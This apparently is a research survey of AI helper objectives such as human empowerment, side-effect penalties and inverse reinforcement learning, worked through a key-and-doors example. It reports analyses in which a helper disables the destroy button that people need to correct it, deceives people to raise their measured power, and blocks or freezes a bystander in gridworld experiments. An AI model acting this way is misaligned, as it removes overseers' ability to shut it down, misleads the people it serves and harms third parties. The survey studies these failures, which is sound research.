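The expectation assumes that the person pursues g, while the helper and everyone else follow their own policies. C is therefore the probability that the person reaches g, discounted for delay. If the person is certain to reach a goal in ten steps, γₕ = 0.99 gives a C of 0.90. The axioms behind C require it to be 0 only for goals the person cannot reach, and to depend only on what would happen if they tried. Other formulas also satisfy these axioms, and the researchers say they chose the simplest.

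A person's power combines their capabilities for all the goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over the possible goals g

Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The logarithm follows from an axiom that power should add across independent situations. The exponent form follows from a second axiom that discounting every capability by the same factor should not change which situation ranks higher.

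The exponent ζ must be greater than 1 because the researchers want reliable options to count for more. For example, suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each with two new outcomes. With ζ = 1, both sums are 2. With ζ = 2, the value the researchers favour, the first person's sum is still 2, but the second's is 4 × (1/2)² = 1.

Suppose the two goals in the room are to get behind the top door and behind the bottom door. The principal picks the right door 95% of the time, ζ is 2, and delays are short enough to ignore.

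| Helper's action | Capability for top | Capability for bottom | Sum of squares | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the key | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.81 | 0.85 |
| Keep the key and open either door on request | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.81 | 0.85 |
| Open the top door | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |

To avoid infinite scores, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* requires every state to belong to at least one goal. In the room, this adds the goal of being on the near side of the wall, which the principal has already attained. Each sum rises by 1, and the scores become 1.49, 1.49, 1 and 0 bits.

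The preference for reliability can make principals less likely to succeed. If the principal picks the right door with probability p, a helper that maximises power hands over the key only when 2p² > 1, which means p must be above about 0.71. If p is 0.65, the helper instead opens a door itself, guaranteeing access to one goal without knowing whether the principal wants it. If the two goals are equally common, principals then succeed half the time, compared with 65% of the time if they had the key.

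The first two rows of the table have the same score, so goal-based power does not rule out Pettit's friendly doorkeeper either. Both papers suggest correcting this by making the helper plan as though it might break down or turn against people. If it has a 10% chance of breaking down before the principal makes a request, keeping the key gives capabilities of 0.855 and a power of 0.55 bits, while handing it over still gives 0.85 bits. This correction comes close to meeting Pettit's requirement that a person's options survive a change in the doorkeeper's attitude, but the designer has to choose the probability of failure.

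### Adding up over people and time

The power of a whole group is

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·Iₕ(s)), summed over the people h

Each term measures one person's lack of power and shrinks towards zero as that person gains more. Adding an all-powerful person therefore leaves P unchanged, as one of the axioms requires. The other axioms require the formula to treat everyone alike and to favour moving power from stronger people to weaker ones. The parameter ξ controls how strongly the formula favours such transfers.

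Suppose ξ = 1 and two people can each choose between two goals. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them is left with a single goal, the sum is more than 1 however many goals the other gains, so P must fall. This protection is weaker in larger groups. If three people have two goals each, the sum is 1.5. If one of them is then left with a single goal while the other two go up to five each, the sum drops to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, so P rises. Setting ξ to 2 protects a person's last choice between goals against gains by up to three others.

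The helper also has to weigh present power against future power. In its general form, the long-term score is

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵘ · 2^(−η·P(sᵤ)))^ρ], summed over the steps u from now on

Here γᵣ is the helper's discount factor, η penalises uneven power over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty about how things will turn out. When ρ = 1, maximising L amounts to minimising the expected discounted sum of 2^(−η·P) over all steps. With η = 1 and no discounting, one bit of power at each of two steps gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, whereas zero bits at the first step and two at the second give 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Steady power is therefore better, even though the total number of bits is the same.

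The axioms permit both formulas that reward unevenness or risk and formulas that penalise them. The researchers chose formulas that penalise them because their main concern is disempowerment.

### Soft maximisation and computing the score

The helper does not always take the best action. It takes each action with probability proportional to

(expected long-term cost after the action)^(−βᵣ)

With βᵣ = 5, the agent is 32 times less likely to choose an action with twice the penalty of another. The researchers prefer this to always choosing the best-scoring action because the model of the world may be wrong, and because the measure probably misses some aspects of power that an agent that strictly maximised it would sacrifice.

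Soft maximisation is risky when mistakes are permanent. Suppose the helper in the room can hand over the key, open either door or do nothing, and considers only the state that its action produces. With βᵣ = 5, ξ = η = 1 and the near-side goal included, it hands over the key 73% of the time and opens a door itself 27% of the time. With βᵣ = 20, it opens a door itself only about 0.2% of the time, but it is then nearly the strict maximiser that the researchers wanted to avoid. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a soft maximiser with access to a switch that destroys the world has some chance of using it. They suggest that the helper could plan as though it will make many mistakes, but make fewer when it acts.

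In a small world that never returns to an earlier state, the helper can compute everything by backward induction. It starts from the end states, where each goal is either attained or not, and works back one step at a time. At each state, it calculates how the person would act under each goal and then its own policy. It then calculates the capabilities, which depend on that policy, and uses them to calculate the power scores.

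For larger worlds, Heitzig and Potham propose learning in two phases. The program first learns how a simulated person would pursue each goal. It then holds that behaviour fixed and trains the helper while estimating people's capabilities. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge but are less sure of the second, because changing the helper's policy changes people's capabilities and therefore the reward the helper learns from.

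### What such a helper would do

The firmest predictions are proofs about very small games, one of which concerns binding commitments. Suppose the principal has two unlabelled buttons, and the helper privately plans to do task A for one and task B for the other. Not knowing the plan, the principal presses at random, so each capability is 0.5 and the squares sum to 0.5. Simply doing task A gives a sum of 1. Labelling the buttons gives 2p², where p is the probability that the principal presses the right one, so labelling is better than simply doing task A if p is above about 0.71. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves that committing is at least as good as not committing for a perfectly rational person and a helper that maximises strictly.

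In another proof, a principal orders A or B, makes a mistake with probability 0.1 at each step, and discounts each step by 0.99. The capability for either goal is 0.89 if the helper obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. The 2025 version recommended asking twice because its formula did not discount one round of waiting.

The calculation assumes that the helper values only the principal's present power. A helper that also values the principal's later power has another reason to delay any irreversible action, because delay lets the principal keep the choice for longer. The researchers expect such a helper to obey eventually, since otherwise the principal could never reach the goal, but their proof does not cover this kind of helper.

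The results on shutdown are less reassuring. In a model with a pause button and a destroy button, the helper usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because it could never help the principal again if it were destroyed. In one numerical example, the principal could attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the helper and 90 without it. The helper left the pause button enabled only if it expected the principal to press it less often than about once every eleven steps. A helper that overrates its own usefulness would therefore disable the controls that people need to correct it.

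Only one simulation tests the objective. Heitzig and Potham trained a helper in a gridworld where a locked door separated one simulated person from the square they wanted to reach. Every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the helper fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The learning method can therefore work in a small world, but the result is weak evidence for goal-based power in particular, since opening the only door also increases discrete choice and empowerment.

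Other predictions are conjectures, some with a worked example. The researchers expect the helper to follow social norms, divide resources fairly and withhold the means of serious self-harm. They also expect it to deceive people when deception raises their power. In their example, each of two people will give way if they expect the other not to. With correct beliefs, one attains their goal for certain and the other with probability 1/3. If the helper makes each believe the other won't give way, both give way and each succeeds with probability 3/4. With ζ = 2 and ξ = η = 1, the deception reduces the helper's loss from 10 to 3.6. The researchers leave open whether this would be undesirable, and suggest an extra penalty on false beliefs for designers who want to discourage it.

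### Who chooses the goals and the model of behaviour

The list of goals can determine what the helper does. In the earlier example, the top door leads to a kitchen of four squares and the bottom door to an empty hall of forty. Opening either door is worth the same if the goals are "reach the kitchen" and "reach the hall", but if every square is a goal, the bottom door gives access to 40 goals and the top door to 4. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges in an appendix that uneven lists can distort the measure and suggests making every state a goal. This removes one of the designer's choices but brings back the weakness of counting states.

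Even a goal that no action affects can change the helper's behaviour under soft maximisation. In the room without the near-side goal, a helper with βᵣ = 5 that never waits opens a door itself 9% of the time. Adding the goal raises this to 27%, because it adds the same constant to every sum, which makes the good and bad actions look more alike.

Some goals do not fit the list because they concern a person's whole path and not the state they end up in. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of never entering a certain room. The helper can represent such goals only if its states record the history, which makes the model much larger. The researchers hope to draw generic goals from language models, so that nobody has to collect data on a particular person, but the helper would then depend on which goals appear in the models' training data.

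The method does not infer the principal's goal, but it needs most of the information that inference would require. To calculate capabilities, the helper needs a model of behaviour that gives the probability of each action under each goal. Bayes' rule uses the same probabilities to infer a goal from observed actions, so a helper that can compute goal-based power could also infer the principal's goal if it had a prior over the list of goals.

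Leaving out the last step keeps the helper from becoming confident in one wrong goal, but the helper can still misjudge the principal's competence. If the principal would pick the right door 95% of the time and the helper believes the figure is 65%, the helper opens a door itself and nearly halves the principal's chance of success. The 2026 paper also warns of the opposite error, in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model and the helper overestimates how much power people have.

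The 2025 model of behaviour assumes that people expect the worst action the helper has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say that they included this assumption to encourage commitments, "not for realism". Adjusting the model to produce good incentives may make its estimates of people's actual capabilities less accurate.

The researchers also describe a compromise in which the helper weights the goals by a changing estimate of what the person wants. If the helper updated this estimate quickly, it would resemble an ordinary assistant, while slow updates would keep it close to the original design. This may well be more useful, but it deliberately reintroduces the need to infer what the person wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that goal-based power is a safe objective on its own, and mention that a system maximising it could manipulate the choice of goals.

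### When helping one person harms another

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tested how a helper that serves only its principal affects a bystander in five-by-five gridworlds. Boxes blocked the way, and reaching a goal made a new one appear elsewhere. The researchers trained one helper to increase the principal's effective empowerment and another to help the principal reach their current goal. They called the second objective "goal inference", although, according to an appendix, this helper observes the goal.

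They then measured the bystander's empowerment over three steps and compared it with the bystander's empowerment beside a helper that acted at random. The table shows the share of layouts, out of 100 for each set of abilities, in which the bystander was worse off.

| What the helper can do | Trained on the principal's empowerment | Trained on the principal's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
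| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective made no significant difference when the helper had to stand next to a box, but it made a large difference when the helper could act from a distance. The researchers suspect that the goal-directed helper froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the principal's way. The empowerment calculation assumes that other people move at random, so the helper using it already allowed for interference and had less to gain from freezing anyone.

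Helpers also harmed the bystander in less obvious ways. In one layout, a helper that could push boxes but not pull them stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In a second, the helper narrowed a passage with boxes and stayed inside it. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, which the helper never moved because the principal had no use for that corner.

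That last case counts as harm only because the baseline is a random helper, which might have moved the box by accident. The bystander would have lost nothing compared with having no helper. The percentages include any loss, however small, so they do not measure how much control bystanders lost. They also do not estimate how common such harm is elsewhere, since the program that generated the layouts always placed the principal where boxes could trap them. The simulated people followed fixed planning rules, so they never adapted to a helper that kept getting in their way.

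As a remedy, the researchers trained a helper to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. They used 110 further layouts in which each person had to collect a key before entering their goal. The helper trained only for the principal had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across those layouts, the bystander's reward rose significantly, but the principal's fell significantly.

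Maximizing a plain sum can still favor taking power from the bystander. If the principal goes from 2 bits to 4 while the bystander goes from 1 bit to 0, the total rises from 3 to 4. The group formula P with ξ = 1 scores this exchange as a loss, because the sum of the two people's terms rises from 0.75 to 1.06. But P gives the principal no priority, so a personal assistant built on it would turn to helping strangers whenever they had less power than its owner. The only simulation of goal-based power included one person, so nobody has yet tested the formula with several people.

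*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also suggests using the group score as a limit on a helper that otherwise serves its own principal. The helper could take only actions that are not expected to reduce the group's long-term power. This would not always protect a bystander. Suppose the principal is stuck at the wall with 0 bits, while a bystander can stay or leave and so has 1 bit. Giving the principal the only key raises them to 1.49 bits but locks the bystander in, leaving the bystander with 0 bits. With ξ = 1, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.36, which means the group's power rises, so the limit allows the helper to give the principal the key.

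## How helping differs from learning alone under an unknown reward

An agent working alone can also be unsure of its reward, and researchers have good methods for several versions of that problem. Such an agent has a reason to keep its own options open only if it expects to learn something. A helper whose principal knows what they want has a reason to keep the principal's options open even if the helper itself expects to learn nothing.

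### Three problems for a lone agent

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, the agent learns its reward by sampling it. In each of T rounds it picks one of K actions and receives a reward rₜ(aₜ) between 0 and 1, without seeing what the other actions would have paid. It has to balance exploring actions it knows little about against exploiting the one that looks best. External regret, as Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define it, compares its earnings with those of the best single action:

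external regret = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ)

Suppose the two doors lock again after every round, a new key appears each time, and a lone agent earns 1 behind one door and 0 behind the other. If the reward stays behind the same door, the agent knows which door is right after one try, so it loses at most one round's reward by exploring. If there is only one key in total, the agent can't try again after opening the wrong door.

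When the reward changes over time, tracking regret is a better measure because it lets the benchmark change its action between a set number of segments. Suppose the top door gives a reward of 1 per round for 50 rounds, and the bottom door does the same for the next 50. An agent that always opens the top door has an external regret of 0, since no single door would have given more than 50 in total. Its tracking regret with two segments is 50, since switching doors after round 50 would have given 100.

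Reward-free exploration separates learning about the environment from learning about the reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) considers an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes and records what happens, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function and must use its records to compute a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

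Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm can do this, with probability at least 1 − κ, for any number of reward functions, even if somebody chooses later ones after seeing the earlier results. The exploration phase takes at most

c · [H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε] episodes, where ι = log(SAH/(κε))

and c is a constant. For every state and time step, the algorithm invents a reward of 1 for being there at that moment and uses an existing learning method to find policies that get there. It then replays those policies at random and records the transitions. The guarantee does not depend on covering states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because those states barely affect the expected return.

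Preparing for every reward takes more experience than preparing for one. In the worst case, any method that prepares for every reward needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes, compared with SAH²/ε² when the reward is known beforehand. With 16 states (S), 5 actions (A), 10 steps (H) and ε = 1, these come to 128,000 and 8,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) finds that this difference disappears in linear Markov decision processes, where transitions and rewards are linear functions of known features. A guarantee that covers every reward suits designers who write rewards by hand and keep revising them, a use that *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) describes.

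An agent that prepares for any reward collects knowledge over episodes that each start afresh. This knowledge does not keep options open within an episode. For example, an agent that knows how to open two doors can open neither once the only key is gone.

### Why a lone agent should act on the average reward

Suppose a lone agent will never learn anything more about θ, the parameter that determines its reward. Let τ be the path of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that it follows. Nothing the agent observes depends on θ, so under a given policy π each path has the same probability P(τ | π) whatever θ is. The expected return is

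Σ_θ P(θ) · Σ_τ P(τ | π) · Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ; θ)

Summing over θ first gives

Σ_τ P(τ | π) · Σₜ γᵗR̄(sₜ), where R̄(s) = Σ_θ P(θ) · R(s; θ)

This is the return of the same policy under one known reward function, the average R̄. The agent should therefore act as if R̄ were its reward. Being able to serve several values of θ doesn't help it, because it must make the same choice whichever value is true. An extra option is useful only if it raises the highest average reward the agent can get.

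A lone agent that holds the key and believes with probability 0.6 that the top door is the rewarded one expects a reward of 0.6 from opening it. If the bottom lock rusted shut, the agent would still expect 0.6. With ten equally likely doors, it expects 0.1 whether it can open all ten or only one.

The proof fails for a helper because the principal acts on θ. The probability of a path is now P(τ | π, θ), which differs between principals, so the sum over θ no longer passes through to the reward. When the helper carries over the key, principals who want the top door go one way and those who want the bottom door go the other. If the principal chooses well and carrying the key costs c, the helper compares

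E[maxₓ R(x; θ)] − c with maxₓ E[R(x; θ)]

where x is the door that opens. The difference between the two expectations is the value of flexibility in Kreps's theory of menus. With ten equally likely doors and c = 0.1, handing over the key is worth 0.9 and opening a door is worth 0.1, even if the helper leaves before the principal opens one.

A lone agent has a reason to keep its options open if it expects to learn its reward later. This is clearest when every state has the same expected reward, so that all policies are equally good for an agent that will never learn more. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* proves that if someone will eventually tell the agent its true reward, its best policy is the one that leaves it most able to pursue whatever reward it is given.

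### When the principal is part of the environment

Shah and colleagues explain in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that when the principal follows a fixed policy, the two-player problem becomes a single-agent problem with a hidden state. The full state is the pair (s, θ), and the helper sees only s. The designer builds the principal's policy, π(a | s, θ), into the environment. The helper still observes the principal's actions, and the transitions and rewards are those of the two-player model with θ held constant.

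The principal is no longer a separate player, so any method for partially observable Markov decision processes applies. In the room, carrying the key to the principal is now equivalent to putting it into a machine that detects θ and opens the matching door. A lone agent would use such a machine too. The important difference is therefore whether something in the environment responds to the hidden reward, a possibility the average-reward argument rules out. That something is usually a second player.

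*AssistanceZero* (2025) shows that planning of this kind can work on a large scale. It extends AlphaZero, a game-playing program that uses a neural network to search ahead, by adding a network that predicts a person's actions and rewards. In a Minecraft task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, the helper outperformed both imitation learning and reinforcement learning without a model of the environment. In a study with people, it significantly reduced the number of actions they took. This is evidence that the help was useful, but it does not show whether people kept control over the outcome.

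If the designer can also choose the principal's policy, the designer can still treat the pair as one agent, an imaginary coordinator who tells the principal what to do for every possible θ. With 5 actions and 10 possible rewards, the coordinator has 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, sets of instructions to choose from for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update* (2018) uses the fact that the principal has full information to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. It also relaxes the assumption that the principal is rational.

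### Learning from someone who is also learning

Real principals change their behaviour as they get used to a helper, so a fixed policy often describes them poorly. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the helper gets the same feedback as a bandit learner working alone, but the meaning of the principal's actions can change while the helper is learning it. The principal gets better feedback and can work out what any pair of actions would have earned.

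Suppose the doors lock again each round, and the principal knocks high or low on the wall to tell the helper which door to open. Either code, "high means top" or "high means bottom", works perfectly if both players use it. If they start with different codes, every round fails until one player switches while the other keeps the same code. If both switch after each failure, they will fail forever because their codes will never match.

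The paper measures success by assistance regret, which compares the players with the best pair of fixed rules. One rule takes the principal from a preference to an action, and the other takes the helper from that action to a response:

assistance regret = α · (total reward of the best pair of rules) − (total reward actually earned)

The players' regret is measured against a share α of the best result. It is at most the sum of the external regret of an idealised planner that controls both players, the helper's tracking regret, and a small error term. Tracking regret compares the helper with a sequence of policies that can change as many times as the planner makes changes. The algorithms therefore make the principal change policy rarely and the helper adapt quickly. The helper has to adapt to changes in the principal's behaviour, rather than to changes in its reward as a lone agent would.

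The number of possible pairs of rules is a serious obstacle. With 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. The algorithms run efficiently because their target is only a fraction α = 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best pair's reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret against this target grows as T^(3/4) over T rounds, which is about 1,000 for 10,000 rounds. If the players agree in advance how to turn sequences of the principal's actions into helper policies, it grows only as √T, or about 100. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in general unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists believe is false.

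These guarantees require the principal to follow a particular learning algorithm too. A person who changed codes arbitrarily or never settled on one would violate the condition that makes the helper's task manageable.

The losses from exploration also fall on different people. A lone bandit bears the losses from its own experiments, and the exploration phase of Jin and colleagues has no losses because reward doesn't count yet. A helper's experiments can lose reward for the principal. If the helper opens the bottom door to find out what a low knock means, the principal may lose that round. Each of the 128,000 episodes in the earlier example would be someone's attempt to get through the wall, and with one key the helper could run only one such experiment.

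### Penalties for side effects

Research on side effects falls between the two problems. The designer may have got the agent's reward function wrong, so the agent should avoid damage that would matter under the right one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests defining a negative side effect as a loss of potential value under the unknown true reward. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proposes that an agent can often preserve its ability to pursue the right objective by preserving its ability to pursue arbitrary ones.

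Attainable utility preservation puts this into a formula. Besides its main reward R, the agent has n auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best return it could get under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The penalty grows with any change in what the agent could achieve, upwards or downwards, and λ sets its weight.

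*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* gives a related penalty a meaning. For an agent that has probability q of learning the true reward at each step, the reward function R′ given earlier leads to the same behaviour as

R̄(s) − (q/(1 − q)) · E[V*(s_baseline) − V*(s)]

where s_baseline is the state that a default policy would have led to by now. The weight q/(1 − q) plays the part of λ. An agent that expects to learn its reward in about ten steps should use q = 0.1, for a weight of 0.11. The paper compares an agent that expects correction to an Uber driver without a customer, who drives to a spot that is convenient for many likely trips. But this formula has no absolute value, and the paper does not derive attainable utility preservation itself.

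The researchers tested the method in small gridworlds, where agents acted for ten steps before the true reward was revealed. Each agent's score combined the reward from those steps with the best return it could still get. In a world where a crate could get stuck in a corner, the agent with the penalty beat one without it on 78% of 1,000 random reward functions. In a world where the hazard was bumping into a walking human, it did better on only 49%, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

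The penalised agent scored far better when the true reward included a penalty for the side effect (by 472 and 495 points in the two worlds). It scored only slightly worse when the true reward was the exact opposite (by 2 and 20 points). It could therefore still serve two contradictory objectives. The designers built the method to avoid these side effects, so the random rewards are a more demanding test. The method reliably improved scores on the random rewards in only one of the two worlds.

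Choosing λ by hand is difficult because a small value gives little protection and a large one stops the agent from doing anything. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, using conformal methods, which set a threshold from past results. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which is useful for a system that makes many similar decisions but of little use to a principal with one key.

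### One key and two sets of options

These methods protect the agent's own abilities. In the model behind *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, the human can only announce the true reward. They cannot move anything in the environment, so they have no physical options for the agent to protect.

A principal who can turn a key is in a different position. Suppose the helper holds the key and has two auxiliary goals, to open the top door itself and to open the bottom door itself. Let Q be 1 for a goal it has reached or can still reach and 0 otherwise. With a belief of 0.6 in the top door, attainable utility preservation gives these scores:

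| Helper's action | Expected reward | Penalty | Total with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the key | 0.9 | λ | −0.1 |
| Open the top door | 0.6 | λ/2 | 0.1 |
| Keep the key and wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Handing over the key is best only while λ is below 0.6. Between 0.6 and 1.2, the helper opens the door it considers more likely, and above 1.2 it keeps the key and does nothing. The more weight the designer puts on preserving options, the less the principal gets to decide, because handing over the key costs the helper the same two options that the principal gains.

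Calculating Q from what the principal could reach does not help by itself. The principal can reach neither goal at first, but can reach both if the helper hands over the key and one if the helper opens a door. The absolute value penalises these gains just as it penalised the losses, so the table stays the same. Penalising changes in both directions helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* explains, but it also removes a helper's incentive to give the principal new capabilities.

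Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use a bonus where attainable utility preservation uses a penalty. The agent imagines that it will receive a second, unknown task once the present one is over, and that every state is equally likely to be the new goal. Its bonus is proportional to the average of

Vᵢ(s) = E[γᴺ]

over the possible goals, where N is the number of steps it would take to reach goal i from state s. An agent that breaks a vase loses the bonus for every future task that needs the vase.

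This bonus also gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In one of the gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a human who will eat it. Eating the sushi would rule out future tasks that involve it, so the agent took the dish off the belt in every episode. In a two-state example with γ = 0.95, the agent prevents a permanent change unless the task that needs the new state is at least 20 times as likely as the task that needs the old one. Similarly, a helper might take the key from a principal about to use it on the top door, because the helper's next task might lie behind the bottom one.

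To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. If nothing happens by chance, the bonus for each task becomes the smaller of the two agents' values:

min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s_baseline))

The agent now gets no bonus for saving the sushi, because the imaginary agent would have let the human eat it. A proof shows that in environments without chance, no policy collects more of this bonus than the baseline does. In the experiments, interference fell from once per episode to zero, and from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode when a neural network estimated the values. The agent also kept a box out of a corner with this method, but not with a simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state. The task required moving the box in a way that the agent could not fully undo, so it lost the simpler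 bonus whatever it did.

Comparing outcomes with what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start also catches delayed harm. In another example, an agent leaves a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, a rule that compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment treats the broken vase as the default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. If the comparison is with never having opened the door, the broken vase counts as a loss.

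With the baseline in place, the helper has no reason to take the principal's key. But if the helper starts with the key, doing nothing means keeping it, so both doors stay within the helper's reach. The baseline therefore also discourages the helper from giving the key away, because doing so loses the bonus for both doors.

The value of a future task, E[γᴺ], is almost the same quantity as a person's capability in goal-based power. The main difference is who takes the N steps. If a designer counts the principal's steps instead of the helper's, giving the principal the key can raise the score, but only without the baseline, which gives no credit for goals the principal could not have reached by default. Those are the goals the principal needs help with. But without the baseline, the helper again has a reason to interfere with anything that narrows the principal's options, including the principal's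 own decision to use the key.

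## Inferring the reward from behaviour

A helper that learns what the principal wants can stop preparing for goals the principal doesn't have. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described one way to learn this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward someone is pursuing from their behaviour, assuming that they pursue it well. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds behaviour that earns a given reward.

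A common method represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as reaching the top door or taking a step. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, gives a rule that changes each weight in proportion to the gap between how often its feature occurs in the recorded behaviour and how often the current model predicts it. Suppose a principal chose the top door on nine of ten recorded visits, while a model with equal weights predicts five. The method raises the top door's weight until the model also predicts nine. If the principal is Boltzmann-rational, this happens when the two doors' weights differ by ln 9, or about 2.2.

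### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that if the observer assumes only that people act optimally, a reward of zero everywhere explains anything they do. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested picking the reward that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This is a sensible convention, but it doesn't prove that the person has that reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data.

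Behaviour does not determine the scale of the reward, because choices depend only on the product of the Boltzmann coefficient and the difference in value. An inferred difference of 2.2 could come from a careful principal with a mild preference or a careless one with a strong preference. A helper would need to know which to decide whether the preference justifies a fixed penalty.

The reward can also differ by what researchers call a potential, a number Φ(s) attached to each state. The altered reward is

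r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Over a whole path, the added terms cancel except the one for the starting state, so both rewards favour the same behaviour. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), these terms are the only ambiguity left once the observer knows the transition probabilities and discount factor and has fixed the noise in people's choices.

This ambiguity is serious for a helper because a helper changes the transitions. Suppose the principal walks from the middle of the wall to the top door and goes through, for a true reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 5 at the door, the altered reward is 4.5 for stepping up to the door and −4 for going through. Both rewards give the walk a value of 0.9. But if the helper blocks the way, so that the principal keeps trying and failing to step up to the door, the altered reward is 4.5 at every step,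 for a discounted total of 45, while the true reward is 0. A helper that maximised the altered reward would therefore block the principal, even though both rewards explain the principal's unaided behaviour equally well.

The helper can also mistake the effect of a fact missing from its model for a preference. If the bottom door's lock is stuck and the helper doesn't know it, a principal who always uses the top door appears to prefer it. The helper would then open the top door for someone who wanted the bottom one. Watching the same person in different conditions can help distinguish between some of these explanations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that demonstrations of the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can narrow down the possible rewards.

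### Updating a belief in the room

A helper need not settle on a single reward. It can keep a belief over several and update it as the principal acts. Suppose the principal starts midway along the wall and walks towards the door they hope to use. A step towards the right door is worth 1 more than a step away from it, and the Boltzmann coefficient is 2. The probability of a step upward is then

e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 if the goal is behind the top door, and 0.12 if it is behind the bottom door.

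If the helper starts with an even belief, one step upward raises its belief in the top door to

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

A second upward step multiplies the odds by e² again and raises the belief to 0.98. A downward step would cancel one upward step.

With a carrying cost of 0.1, this helper hands over the key when its belief that the principal wants the top door is 0.5 or 0.88. Although nobody programmed it to value options, it keeps both doors available because it might otherwise open the wrong one. At 0.98, it opens the top door, and the bottom door stays shut permanently.

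Two steps are enough only if the helper has the right coefficient. If the principal wanders more than the helper assumes, so that the true coefficient is 0.5, two steps upward justify a belief of only 0.73. The helper's belief is still 0.98, so it opens the door and earns 0.73 on average, when handing over the key would have earned 0.9. The calculation also assumes that the principal makes a new choice at the second step. If the principal tends to keep walking in the same direction, the second step adds little evidence, and the helper's belief should have stayed at about 0.88.

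### When the observer also acts

Inverse reinforcement learning was designed for a passive observer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using it for a helper. The first is that a robot that copied a person's reward would try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward. The second flaw is harder to fix: the method assumes that people act as efficiently as possible. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, even though this delays the coffee.

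The hidden-goal problems of Fern and colleagues already included a helper that acts, but they treat the person as part of the environment, with a goal that the helper cannot see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the person a second player, in what researchers now call an assistance game. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the helper a reason to learn, without the designer writing teaching or learning into the objective.

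In one example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform belief about θ. After watching, it should act on the mean of its updated belief. It makes 50 of each, which leaves the person with both items, only when that mean is close to even, between 4/9 and 5/9. Otherwise, 90 of the item it estimates to be more valuable have a higher expected worth.

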